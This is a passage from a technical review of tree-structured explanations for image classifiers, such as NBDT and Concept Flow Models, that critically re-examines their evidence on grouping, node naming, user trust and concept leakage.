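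These experiments show that grouping matters for this kind of classifier, but they are weaker evidence about an ordinary network's own hierarchy. One reason is that every fork has to separate classes using a small set of named concepts. A few concepts can describe what separates animals from vehicles, but perhaps not what separates two arbitrary collections of classes. Without that restriction, the tree classifier nearly matched a linear one. However, the paper doesn't report the unrestricted version on a random tree, so we don't know how much of the random tree's deficit comes from the limited concepts.

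The second reason is that the image encoder was CLIP, which learned by matching images with text and stayed frozen. The neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues describe arises when training on fixed class labels shapes a network's activations, so CLIP's class averages may keep similarities between classes that an ordinary classifier's averages lose.

How the random tree is made also matters. Clustering random vectors changes the tree's shape as well as its groups, so a lopsided random tree may do badly because of its shape. Shuffling the class names among the leaves of the real tree avoids this. Flores Garcia, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) did this in *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition*. Their network learns to recognise an instrument from a few recordings by averaging their activations, and it represents a family of instruments by the average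 of its members' averages, much as NBDT represents an inner node. They trained it with a standard taxonomy based on how instruments produce sound, and with ten shuffled versions of it, then tested it on instruments that were not in the training data.

The best shuffled tree's F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) was not statistically significantly different from the real taxonomy's, while the worst one scored significantly below a model with no hierarchy. Testing only one shuffled tree could therefore have suggested either that the grouping is irrelevant or that it is crucial. Even with ten shuffled trees, a real tree that is no better than its shuffled versions has a 1 in 11 chance of beating them all. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 99 shuffled trees.

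The model trained on the best shuffled tree made much more severe mistakes, judged by its own tree, than the model trained on the real taxonomy. Flores Garcia and colleagues measured severity by how far up the tree one has to go to find a group containing both the correct and the predicted instrument. The model trained on the shuffled tree had learned to recognise the instruments without learning families that extended to new ones.

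Bertinetto and colleagues found a similar split between accuracy and the severity of mistakes in image networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on iNaturalist'19, which contains photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological taxonomy, using losses that take the taxonomy into account. When they randomised the taxonomy and retrained, mistakes became much more severe as measured on the random tree, but at several settings the network made fewer mistakes overall than with the real taxonomy. They speculate that a realistic hierarchy limits which correlations the network can use to reduce its error.

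There may be a simpler explanation for the result with at least one of their losses, which gives part of the credit for each image to classes near the right one in the tree. With the real taxonomy, that credit goes to similar species and blurs the distinctions that are hardest to learn. With a random taxonomy, it mostly goes to species that the network can easily distinguish. The tree supervision loss also raises the scores of siblings, so it could have the same side effect. Either way, the more accurate tree doesn't necessarily reflect similarities between the classes better.

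One possible test of an induced hierarchy uses mistake severity and needs no retraining. For each mistake the original network makes on test images, the analyst finds the smallest group that contains both the right and the predicted class. If the tree reflects the network's behaviour, these groups should be smaller on average than in trees with shuffled leaves. Some agreement is expected anyway, because classes with similar weight rows always get similar logits. A positive result would show that the tree predicts which classes the network confuses, but not that any layer computes the groups.

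### Structure that appears early and fades

If training tends to erase similarities between class vectors, a hierarchy may be easier to find at an earlier stage. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explain why a network might learn broad distinctions first. They analyse deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, as they learn to predict the properties of items such as a canary or an oak. The relation between items and properties breaks down into modes, each of which links a distinction between items to the properties that vary with it. Starting from a small initial value $\epsilon$, a network with one hidden layer learns a mode of strength $s$ in a time of about

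$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the overall pace. Stronger modes take less time, and broad distinctions tend to be stronger because more items and properties share them.

A small example modelled on theirs uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The mode that separates animals from plants is about 1.73 times as strong as the modes that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. If the weaker modes have strength 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the network learns the broad distinction in 62% of the time it needs for the finer ones. A network with no hidden layer would learn all the modes at the same relative pace, so the order of learning depends on depth.

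The theory supports a classifier's hierarchy only indirectly. In this example, the training targets contain the hierarchy, because the canary and the salmon share properties that the network must predict. An ordinary classifier's target is a single label, and the label "cat" has no more in common with "dog" than with "truck". Any hierarchy must therefore come from similarities among the input images, but Saxe and colleagues assume such similarities are negligible to solve their equations.

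Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied the case of single labels by training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on three artificial languages. In the simplest one, each input describes a colour and a shape in words such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the network must predict one of eight labels such as "red circle". The labels carry no information about shared colours or shapes. At regular intervals, the researchers checked whether the similarity between last-layer activations depended on the number of shared attributes, or whether only inputs with the same label had similar activations.

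Around epoch 30, the activations closely followed the shared attributes, with a correlation near 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000, the larger models had moved most of the way to the collapsed arrangement. Both phases were stronger in larger models, so a lack of room to keep the labels apart does not explain the early structure. The same rise and fall appeared in a language with sentence-like templates and in one with nested phrases, although the narrowest models trained on the nested language kept much of the early structure to the end. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies found related classes close together in image classifiers trained on CIFAR labels, in apparent conflict with neural collapse. They did not test image classifiers, and they trained their networks on small datasets for thousands of epochs.

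The colour-and-shape language also shows that real structure need not form a tree. If similarity depends only on shared attributes, two classes that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, and two that share neither have a cosine of 0. The closest pairs therefore all tie at a distance of 0.5. Depending on how the ties are broken, average linkage may group the four red classes and the four blue ones and join the two colours at a height of 0.875, or it may pair the classes by shape and join those pairs at 0.75.

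Both trees have clear steps in their merge heights, but each groups the items cleanly by only one of the two attributes. Comparing each pair's actual distance with the height at which the tree joins them would show what the tree leaves out. In the colour tree, for example, red circle and blue circle are 0.5 apart but join only at 0.875. *Concept Flow Models* acknowledges this limitation, noting that a fixed tree may not suit classes with several overlapping categories.

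The evidence on the best time to build NBDT's tree is only indirect. Wan and colleagues tested four schedules for rebuilding it during training.

| Epochs of rebuilding | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 67 to 120, every 10 | 94.88% | 76.04% |
| 90 to 140, every 10 | 94.29% | 75.44% |
| 90 to 140, every 20 | 94.52% | 75.08% |
| Once, at 120 | 94.52% | 74.97% |

The schedule with the earliest start did best on both datasets, as one might expect if similarities between classes are clearer early in training. But it also gave the network more time to adapt to a tree, and a tree built from fully trained weights did even better on CIFAR-100. The paper reports only accuracies, not the trees or their merge heights, so it doesn't show whether the groups changed or faded during training. Clustering the weights saved at successive epochs would show this.

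A tree from an early epoch may describe structure that the finished network no longer has. The finished network's earlier layers are a more promising basis for explaining it. Zhao and colleagues found that similarity by label was generally strongest near the output, while similarity by shared attributes could remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers. A tree for those layers would have to come from class averages.

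## Naming the groups and reading a prediction's path

Clustering gives each inner node a vector and a list of classes, but no name. Once someone names the nodes, a prediction can be read as a path such as "animal, carnivore, cat". The path is just as readable when the names don't describe what the network responds to, so the names need separate evidence.

### Names from the class labels

Wan and colleagues take their names from WordNet. For each inner node, they find the ancestors that all its classes have in common and pick the most specific one. Cat and dog, for example, share "mammal" and "living thing", so their parent node becomes "mammal". (WordNet has an even closer shared ancestor, "carnivore", which is the name NBDT's software prints on the path to cat.)

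This naming procedure uses neither images nor weights, so it would also name the groups in a tree that grouped classes at random. Those names would tend to be vaguer, because one unrelated class can make the closest shared ancestor much more general. For example, a weaker network's tree grouped airplane, cat and frog, whose closest shared entry is about as general as "object".

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measure how far such a name overstates a group. Their "ontological coverage" divides the number of classes in a group $C$ by the number of classes in the dataset that fall under its name $h$, written $L(h)$:

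$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

Olson and colleagues applied the measure to features that sparse autoencoders had found in an image model. One feature responded to seven bird species, but ImageNet has about 59 bird classes, so the coverage of "bird" was only 0.119. In CIFAR-10, a group of bird and deer would be named "vertebrate", which also covers cat, dog, frog and horse, so its coverage would be one third. They caution that the measure can give too low a score to a group that is coherent except for one member.

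A name can also be right for its group but fail to distinguish it from the group on the other branch. One fork in an NBDT for CIFAR-10 separates "placental" from "vertebrate", although every placental mammal is a vertebrate. The "vertebrate" branch probably holds bird and frog, and "vertebrate" is their closest shared ancestor. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) describes the same problem. When a language model labels one cluster at a time, its labels may suit the cluster but be too vague to distinguish it from the others.

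WordNet's nouns leave out much of what classes can have in common. Pencils and wires are both cylindrical, and fish and boats are both found in water, but neither pair has a WordNet ancestor that expresses what they share. Wan and colleagues found WordNet names for every node of a CIFAR-10 tree, but only for some nodes of an ImageNet tree.

A language model has no such gaps. *Concept Flow Models* gives GPT-4.1 the class names below each node and asks for concise, mutually exclusive group names, which should prevent pairs like "placental" and "vertebrate". It recommends that people review the tree and its names in specialised domains. But the language model still receives only class names. Given bird and deer, it could easily suggest "wildlife", though the names don't show whether the classifier grouped the animals by their bodies or by the trees in the background.

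One control is to have the language model name random groups. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which generates descriptions of what a model's features respond to, shuffled text samples into random clusters and had a language model describe them. It also reassigned existing descriptions to the wrong features. In both cases, the descriptions predicted the features' activations little better than chance. An analyst could apply this control to a class tree by having the model name shuffled groups and checking whether those names fail a test that the real names pass.

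A third approach starts from the node's vector instead of its classes. Schwalbe and colleagues compare each node vector in a vision-language model with the text embeddings of WordNet entries and assign the closest matches, using each entry only once. This uses the model's own geometry, but it assigns a name even when no entry fits well. For example, it named the group of bird and deer "avifaunal", which means "relating to birds". The method also requires a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder, which an ordinary classifier doesn't have.

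Choosing a tree because its groups are easy to name could make it a worse explanation. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and type of embedding, Schwalbe and colleagues found that trees closer to human taxonomies kept less of the model's ordinary accuracy, with correlations of −0.63, −0.61 and −0.18 for three reference taxonomies. Part of this relationship may come from differences between datasets. Trees over 200 bird species match a general taxonomy almost perfectly, perhaps because it has few distinctions among birds that a tree could get wrong. They also lose much more accuracy than trees over CIFAR-10's ten classes. Correlations within each dataset would be more informative.

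### Testing a name on new classes

Nothing in the clustering forces a node to separate kinds of object. In a CIFAR-100 tree, Wan and colleagues found some groups that they could call "vehicle" or "household item", and others for which "cylindrical" or "blue background" seemed a better description. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Suggest a meaning for the node, such as "animal or vehicle", from WordNet or by looking at the classes on each side.
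2. Collect images of classes that the network was not trained on but that the suggested meaning covers, such as elephants.
3. Pass the images through the node and record which branch each one takes.
4. Calculate the share that took the expected branch. If it is low, try another meaning.

They ran this test on a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with new classes from CIFAR-100. At the root, which they named "animal or vehicle" using WordNet, accuracy was between 80% and 95% for the new classes they show on each side. In an earlier demonstration, they traced a zebra, also absent from CIFAR-10, to "animal" and then "ungulate" (hoofed animal).

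A larger test compared an NBDT with a plain ResNet18 on images from TinyImageNet. The researchers judged the NBDT by the node's choice of branch and the ResNet18 by whether its predicted class belonged to the right group.

| Choice at the node | Classes tested | Plain network | NBDT | Always the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% | 83.1% |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% | 69.4% |
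| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% | 68.4% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% | 77.8% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the NBDT generalises better to new classes, by 8 to 16 points, but the comparison favours the NBDT in the last three rows. A node that chooses between carnivores and ungulates has only two options, while the plain network can also predict "frog" or "truck", which are both wrong. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time for the node and about 20% for the plain network, because each group contains only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. A fairer baseline would take the plain network's highest logit among the classes below that node. The first row doesn't have this problem, because every CIFAR-10 class is either an animal or a vehicle.

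The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the score a node would get by sending every image to its larger side. I calculated it by sorting TinyImageNet's class list by WordNet, which gives 59 animals and 12 vehicles; 25 placental mammals and 11 other vertebrates; 13 carnivores and 6 ungulates; and 7 motor vehicles and 2 craft. Each pair adds up to the paper's class count for that node, and TinyImageNet has the same number of images in each class. The NBDT ties this score in the last row and doesn't beat it in any row.

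The nodes may still be responding to their input. A node that sent 75% of animals and 75% of vehicles the right way would clearly be separating them, and it would score 75% overall. But a node that mostly answers "animal" could get the same overall score. Separate scores for the two sides would distinguish these cases. The CIFAR-100 test includes them, so it is better evidence that the root separates animals from vehicles. The other three names have no comparable support.

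Some of the TinyImageNet classes are also not as new as the test requires. Nine of the 13 carnivores are dog breeds or domestic cats, and CIFAR-10 already has classes for dogs and cats.

A name can also pass the test when it is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends checking how a score responds to deliberate errors in the labels. The score should fall if one removes the label from some of the inputs that show a concept, or adds it to random inputs. The four-step test fails the first of these checks. If the analyst had named the root "mammal or vehicle", the test images would have been mammals and vehicles, and the name could have scored just as well as "animal or vehicle". To detect the error, the analyst would need to test images that the name excludes, such as birds, and see whether they take the mammal branch too.

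### A node that responds to the sea

Two names for a group can also pass the same test for different reasons. In WordNet, the closest shared ancestor of airplane and ship is "craft". Photographs of airplanes and ships usually contain a lot of blue, so "things against a blue background" would fit the two classes just as well, and most new pictures of boats and aircraft would fit both names.

Pictures with the background but no craft can show whether the background alone leads the network to this group. Wan and colleagues passed TinyImageNet's "seashore" images through a CIFAR-10 tree, and 88% of them ended up in a group they call "vehicle with blue context", most of them at ship. They conclude that the model relies on context. The result does show that the background is enough to send an image down this branch, which readers would not expect from the name "craft". It doesn't show that the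 network would misclassify a ship in a dry dock, because CIFAR-10 has no correct class for a beach and the network had to assign one anyway.

Their second example was the teddy bear, which is new to the network and usually appears in new settings too. The tree sent 90% of these images to "animal" and 30% to dog, the most common single class. An even split among the six animals would have put 15% at each. Wan and colleagues take this as generalisation to stuffed animals, and attribute the preference for dog to similar colour and texture. But a teddy bear is not an animal, so under the four-step test the result counts against the name "animal". "Furry or animal-shaped" might describe the branch better.

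The most useful test images are therefore those that would take different branches under rival names, such as boats on land, fish under water or animals in a car park. The analyst could also keep the object and replace its background. If the branch changes, the node depends on the background, whatever the node is called.

Step four of the test, trying another meaning if the first one fails, raises the chance of finding a good name but also of accepting a false one. Suppose there are nine test classes, as there are for motor vehicles and craft, and all the images of a class take the same branch. A meaningless name would match at least seven of the nine classes by luck 9% of the time. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one name matches that well is 61%. An analyst who tries several names should therefore check the chosen one on a fresh test set made up of different classes,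 not just new images of the same ones.

### Uncertain steps on the path

Each step in a path has a probability as well as a name, so the path can show where a prediction was uncertain. *Concept Flow Models* includes a picture of a parking meter that its tree classified as a reel. The tree put the image under "Objects & Structures" with almost complete certainty, then gave "Everyday Objects & Apparel" 69% and "Structures & Vehicles" 31%, and finally chose reel with 99%. The probability of reel is the product of the probabilities along the path, about 69%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the second step.

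A group's name can be wrong even when the model is certain at every step. In the same paper, a picture of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk passes through "Personal Actions and Instrument Play" with a probability of 98.85%, then through "Physical Activities" to the correct answer. The first name seems odd for weightlifting, but it covers a mixed group that contains the right class.

Schwalbe and colleagues' method stops partway down the tree when the next step is uncertain. At each node, it sets a threshold at the 1st percentile of the similarities observed in training. If an image's similarity to the best-matching child falls below that threshold, the tree returns the current group as its answer. A picture of a coach might then get the answer "vehicle" instead of a wrong guess at a particular kind. On the datasets with 100 or more classes, early stopping brought answers closer to the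 last correct node on the path, but not closer to the true class in a human-made taxonomy. On ImageNet, the average distance to the true class in that taxonomy was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without.

Wan and colleagues use the path to look for images with ambiguous labels. Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is, and for a fork with two branches and a probability $p$ for one of them, it is

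$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An even split has an entropy of 1, and a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. The researchers define "path entropy" as the highest entropy on the path minus the lowest. If a path's three steps have probabilities of 99%, 55% and 98%, their entropies are 0.08, 0.99 and 0.14, so the path entropy is 0.91. If every step has a probability of 55%, the path entropy is zero. A high path entropy therefore means that the probabilities strongly favored one branch at some steps but were almost even at another. The researchers expect this when an image fits two classes equally well, for example because it shows two different animals.

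They tested the idea by training models on TinyImageNet and using them to rank ImageNet's validation images. About half of the top-ranked images they show contain two objects that could each plausibly be the label. For comparison, they ranked the images with a plain ResNet18, looking for images whose top two classes had close scores and whose other classes scored much lower. Half of those images belonged to classes the network had been trained on, such as bee, orange and banana, and were not visibly ambiguous.

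The evidence is only a small gallery of images, which the researchers judged themselves, apparently knowing which method had picked each one. They don't report how many ambiguous images path entropy finds or misses across the dataset. The models had also learned only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a step may be uncertain just because the right class was not among those 200. A proper test would mix the two sets of top-ranked images, have people label them without knowing which method picked each one, and count how many in each set are ambiguous.

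The averages in NBDT's node scores can also produce high path entropy for a perfectly clear image. In a balanced tree over 200 classes with the evenly spaced class vectors of neural collapse, an activation of length 10 that points exactly along its class vector gives the two branches at the root scores that differ by only 0.1. The correct branch therefore gets a probability of 52.5%, although the choice at the last step is almost certain. The path entropy is nearly 1, the maximum for a binary tree. Training with the tree supervision loss should reduce this effect, but anyone using path entropy should first check how high it is for ordinary images.

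### Can people use the path to find mistakes?

Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can check its prediction and tell when it has made a sizable mistake, a definition they take from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In several surveys, all using ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10, they compared tree paths with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction.

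In the first survey, each participant saw three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. Participants saw an explanation for each image but not the final prediction. They got 87 of 600 answers right with saliency maps and class probabilities, and 237 of 600 with tree paths, which the paper describes as nearly three times better.

Guessing would give about 200 right answers, and rarely fewer than 177 or more than 223 if the answers were independent. The tree paths therefore helped, but only by about six percentage points. Most of the threefold difference arises because the saliency group did far worse than guessing. Wan and colleagues call the task nearly impossible with saliency maps, since these usually highlight the main object whether the prediction is right or wrong. That would explain a score near 200, but the saliency group scored 87. Something in the images or the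 display must have steered people towards a correctly classified image, and without knowing what it was, we can't treat the saliency score as a fair baseline.

The survey also made the tree harder to use by hiding the last step of each path. About 37% of NBDT's errors occur at a final choice between two classes, and participants couldn't see those. If the same share applied to the survey images and people guessed on those errors, they would have got about 74 of 222 right. The other 163 right answers would have come from the 378 cases with a visible wrong turn, so people would have found the mistake in only 43% of the cases where they could see it.

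*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found even less benefit with another decision tree, ProtoTree, which classifies birds by checking for small image patches that resemble examples from training. Participants believed 66.0% of its correct predictions and 62.8% of its wrong ones. When asked to point to the first step they disagreed with, they were right about whether the prediction was correct 52.8% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so the format itself had not confused them. If its names are accurate, NBDT's steps should be easier to check, since most people can tell whether a picture shows an animal but may not know whether two patches of feathers match.

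### More trust, or unearned trust

The next NBDT surveys asked people to classify images so blurred that they had to rely on the models. Without help, 163 of 600 answers were right (27.2%). Other participants saw two predictions for each image, one from the original network with a saliency map and one from the NBDT with its path. As mentioned earlier, the two models disagreed on all of these images, and each was right 30% of the time.

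With this help, participants gave 255 correct answers out of 600 (42.5%). They agreed with the NBDT in 312 cases (52%), with the original network in 167 (28%), and with neither in 119. Wan and colleagues regard the preference for the NBDT as an improvement in trust.

But the two models were equally reliable on these images, so the preference had no basis in accuracy. The NBDT was right in only 180 of the 600 cases, so at least 132 of the 312 times participants agreed with it, it was wrong. A path may be more persuasive than a saliency map, especially when the image is too blurred for a map to show much. A more charitable explanation is that a path can be partly right. Someone who can make out an animal has some reason to prefer "animal, mammal, cat" to "truck", even if the animal is not a cat.

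Participants did benefit from the predictions, since choosing between the two models at random would have given only 30% right answers. But no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the survey can't show whether the paths contributed to the improvement. It also reports only how often people followed each model overall, without separating the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

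In the final survey, participants saw the same prediction from two "experts", one explained with a saliency map and the other with a tree path, and chose which they trusted more, or neither. Of the 374 people who picked one, 65.9% preferred the NBDT, which used the tree path. The share rose to 73.5% on misclassified images. Wan and colleagues count this as further support for trust in the NBDT. But trust does the most harm when the prediction is wrong, and the survey did not ask whether participants believed the prediction. Some may have preferred the tree path because it made the error easier to see.

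Earlier and later studies are reason to take the unfavourable one seriously. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, whose questions the NBDT surveys adapted, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. Showing people how the model worked did not make them follow it more when that would have helped. In the first two experiments, it also made them less likely to correct the model's large errors on apartments with unusual features, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. This difference essentially disappeared when the display pointed out the unusual features.

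In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate. They were 49.8% accurate after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. People still value explanations enough to give up some accuracy for them. Participants in a study by Kim and colleagues said a model without explanations would have to be more accurate for them to prefer it, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and up to 10.9 for high-risk ones.

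Researchers could test whether people are right to trust tree paths by showing all participants the same NBDT predictions, some right and some wrong, but showing the paths to only half the participants. If the paths help, people who see them should accept more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. If they accept more of both, the paths are increasing their trust without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

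## Trees whose nodes test named concepts

Someone who names a group after building the tree may choose a name that describes it badly. The alternative is to start with a list of named concepts, such as "striped" or "door open", and build a tree whose nodes test for them, though a test may still respond to something other than what its name suggests.

### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, build such a tree for an existing network. They cut the network at one layer, so that the layers before the cut produce an activation and the layers after it turn the activation into class scores. The method then has five steps:

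1. For each concept, collect images that show it and images that don't.
2. Copy the layers after the cut, give the copy a yes-or-no output, and train it to detect the concept from the activations. The layers before the cut stay fixed.
3. Drop any concept whose detector is inaccurate.
4. Run a set of typical images, which need no labels, through both the network and the detectors.
5. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the detectors' outputs, testing one concept at each node.

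The tree learns from the network's predictions instead of the true labels, so it should reproduce the network's mistakes too. In the 1990s, TREPAN also built trees from a network's predictions, but their nodes tested the network's inputs rather than concepts found in its activations.

The detectors copy the network's later layers because a linear detector can miss a concept that those layers could find. To show this, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili trained AlexNet, an early image network, on photographs of cats and dogs with the matching word written across each one. At the third layer, the copied layers showed that the word "cat" rules out the class dog, but a linear detector did not. They argue that if even a copy of the later layers can't detect a concept, the network can't be using it. But a copy that detects a concept doesn't prove that the network uses it, because retraining gives the copy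 new weights, which may pick out something that the original layers ignore.

They also score how necessary a concept is for a class. Let $T$ be the probability the network gives the class and $C$ the probability the detector gives the concept. At a threshold $t$, a counterexample is an image with $T > t$ and $C < 1-t$. The score combines two shares,

$$P = \Pr(C > 1-t \mid T > t), \qquad R = \Pr(T < t \mid C < 1-t), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

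and averages $F$ over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If $C$ and $T$ are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $P = R = t$ and the score is 0.5, which the paper treats as the mark of no relationship.

But the outputs of a trained classifier mostly lie close to 0 or 1. Suppose an unrelated concept appears in 90% of images and the class appears in one in 365. Then $P$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.997 at almost every threshold, which gives a score of 0.95. Any common concept will therefore seem necessary for any rare class. The same concept's score for other classes would be a better baseline.

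The paper's examples include a tree for the class "zen garden" in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place, and another for a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4. In the X-ray tree, a sign of disease usually leads to a higher grade, as a doctor would expect.

Neither example comes with a fidelity figure. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili say that low fidelity may mean the chosen concepts leave out something the network uses. The X-rays, for instance, still show a letter marking the left or right leg. If the network had learned to use that letter, a tree limited to medical concepts could not fully reproduce its grades.

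Low fidelity can also come from inaccurate detectors or from a tree that is too small. One way to find the cause is to fit a more flexible model, such as a small neural network, to the same detector outputs. If that model matches the original network well, the tree was too simple. If it doesn't, the outputs lack information that the network has, either because a concept is missing or because a detector is inaccurate.

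Each detector also needs to be checked individually. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili sorted images by the output of some detectors from earlier work. The detectors for sheep, cow and elephant all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse track, so a tree node labelled "sheep" would have tested for bare ground.

### How a Concept Flow Model decides

*Concept Flow Models* builds a new classifier rather than explaining an existing one. It starts from the concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in 2020, which scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Later versions avoid labelling concepts by using CLIP. Each concept's score is the similarity between the embedding of the image and that of a phrase such as "has wings". One linear layer then weighs all the scores at once. A Concept Flow Model replaces this layer with a tree and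 gives each inner node its own phrases.

To build the tree of classes, the researchers average each class's CLIP image embeddings, cluster the averages with Ward linkage and prune the result. A language model generates the phrases, which are short visual descriptions based on sample images of each class. For the main comparisons, the researchers instead reused phrases from LaBo, an earlier flat model. A node's candidate phrases are those for all the classes below it, except any that contain a class name or nearly duplicate another phrase.

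To choose among the candidate phrases, the method fits a classifier to their similarity scores using Lasso, a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them to exactly zero. It then ranks each phrase by the sum of its absolute weights and keeps the top ones.

At node $v$, the probability of moving to child $c$ is

$$p(c \mid v) = \mathrm{softmax}_c\!\left(\frac{\tilde z\, \tilde C_v^{\top} W_v}{T_v}\right)$$

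Here $\tilde z$ is the image embedding, scaled to length one, and $\tilde C_v$ has one row per phrase, scaled in the same way. Their product gives the similarity between the image and each phrase. The matrix $W_v$ holds a weight for each pair of phrase and child, and $T_v$ is a learned temperature. Smaller values of $T_v$ make the choice sharper.

Suppose a node has only the phrases "fur texture" and "side doors", and an image's similarities to them are 0.30 and 0.20. If fur has weight 10 for "animal" and −10 for "vehicle", and doors have the opposite weights, the scores are 1 for "animal" and −1 for "vehicle". Dividing by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them to 2 and −2, which gives "animal" a probability of 98%.

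A class's score is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned factor $b_k$ for that class:

$$P(k) = b_k \prod_{(v \to c)\ \text{on the path to}\ k} p(c \mid v)$$

Training minimises $-\log P(y)$ for the right class $y$. It changes only the weights, temperatures and class factors, while CLIP stays frozen. With the formula as printed, training could lower the loss indefinitely by raising every $b_k$, so the code presumably rescales the scores. Removing the temperatures lowers accuracy on the bird dataset CUB-200 from 65.79% to 62.62%, and removing the class factors lowers accuracy on the action dataset UCF-101 from 85.44% to 81.72%.

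Multiplying $\tilde C_v^{\top}$ by $W_v$ gives one vector per child, so each node still compares dot products with the activation, as in NBDT. Here, though, these vectors must be weighted sums of the node's phrase vectors. How much the phrases restrict the node depends on how many there are.

### Information leakage

The CLIP embeddings in these experiments have 512 entries. A weighted sum of 512 linearly independent phrase vectors can produce any such vector, so the model can learn whatever an ordinary linear classifier could, regardless of what the phrases mean. This is an extreme case of information leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts' names express. In one example, a flat model classified a picture of a cat partly by the picture's scores for "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

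To measure leakage, *Concept Flow Models* replaced the relevant phrases with strings of one to five random dictionary words. The table shows accuracy with the random phrases and with the relevant ones. The flat model with relevant phrases is LaBo.

| Dataset | Flat, random | Flat, relevant | Tree, random | Tree, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.20% | 90.93% | 76.46% | 91.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.50% | 70.98% | 62.00% | 72.29% |
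| UCF-101 | 79.15% | 84.62% | 72.76% | 84.60% |
| CUB-200 | 52.23% | 65.13% | 47.08% | 65.68% |
| TinyImageNet | 68.78% | 69.86% | 64.89% | 70.79% |
| ImageNet | 72.82% | 72.86% | 69.61% | 72.88% |

Replacing the 60 relevant phrases with meaningless ones lowers the flat model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two points and the tree's by 15. With relevant phrases, the tree is about as accurate as the flat model, and the paper reports that it uses an average of 6.9 effective concepts per class, compared with 57.7 for the flat model.

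The figure of 6.9 is hard to reconcile with the design. Each of the four inner nodes has at least two of the ten classes below it, so a phrase at any node is on the path to at least a fifth of the classes. Sixty phrases would put an average of at least 12 on each path. Either the count excludes some phrases or the tree uses fewer than its budget allows.

Random phrases give a tree lower accuracy than a flat model with the same total number of phrases, because each node gets only a few. A tree with 64 random phrases, or 16 per node, scored 75.95%. This is close to the scores of a flat model with 16 random phrases, which were 76.86% in one set of runs and 72.02% in another. With 60 random phrases in total, accuracy fell from 88.41% with one inner node, which is effectively a flat model, to 54.05% with nine.

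The protection weakens when the budget is large. The ImageNet tree has 1,000 phrases, five inner nodes and 339 effective concepts per class. Using random phrases instead lowers its score by only about three points, and 339 concepts are too many for a person to check by eye.

Even the 15-point gap on CIFAR-10 overstates how much the meaning of the phrases matters, because Lasso chose the relevant phrases for their ability to separate the classes, while the random phrases seem to have come from the pool without any selection. Another experiment in the paper helps distinguish the effect of meaning from that of selection by including a tree whose phrases were drawn at random from the relevant candidates.

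| Dataset | Random words | Relevant, drawn at random | Relevant, chosen by Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.46% | 81.25% | 92.26% |
| UCF-101 | 72.76% | 81.79% | 85.44% |
| CUB-200 | 47.08% | 57.54% | 65.79% |

The first column comes from the main experiment and the other two from the later one, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. On CIFAR-10, relevance seems to add about five points and selection another 11. On UCF-101, relevance adds more than selection. The experiments lack a control tree that uses Lasso to choose from thousands of random phrases. If that tree's accuracy came close to 92% on CIFAR-10, the real tree's high accuracy would be little evidence that its phrases correspond to anything in the model.

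The method of selecting concepts also complicates a comparison between the tree and a flat model with equally few effective concepts. With five per class on CIFAR-10, the tree scored 90.66% and the flat model 85.85%. With three, the scores were 90.61% and 84.41%. *Concept Flow Models* attributes the difference to the tree structure, but the flat model's phrases came from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and were not chosen with Lasso. Replacing Lasso with LaBo's selection method in the tree lowered accuracy by five points, about the size of the gap between the two models.

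### Phrases that don't match the picture

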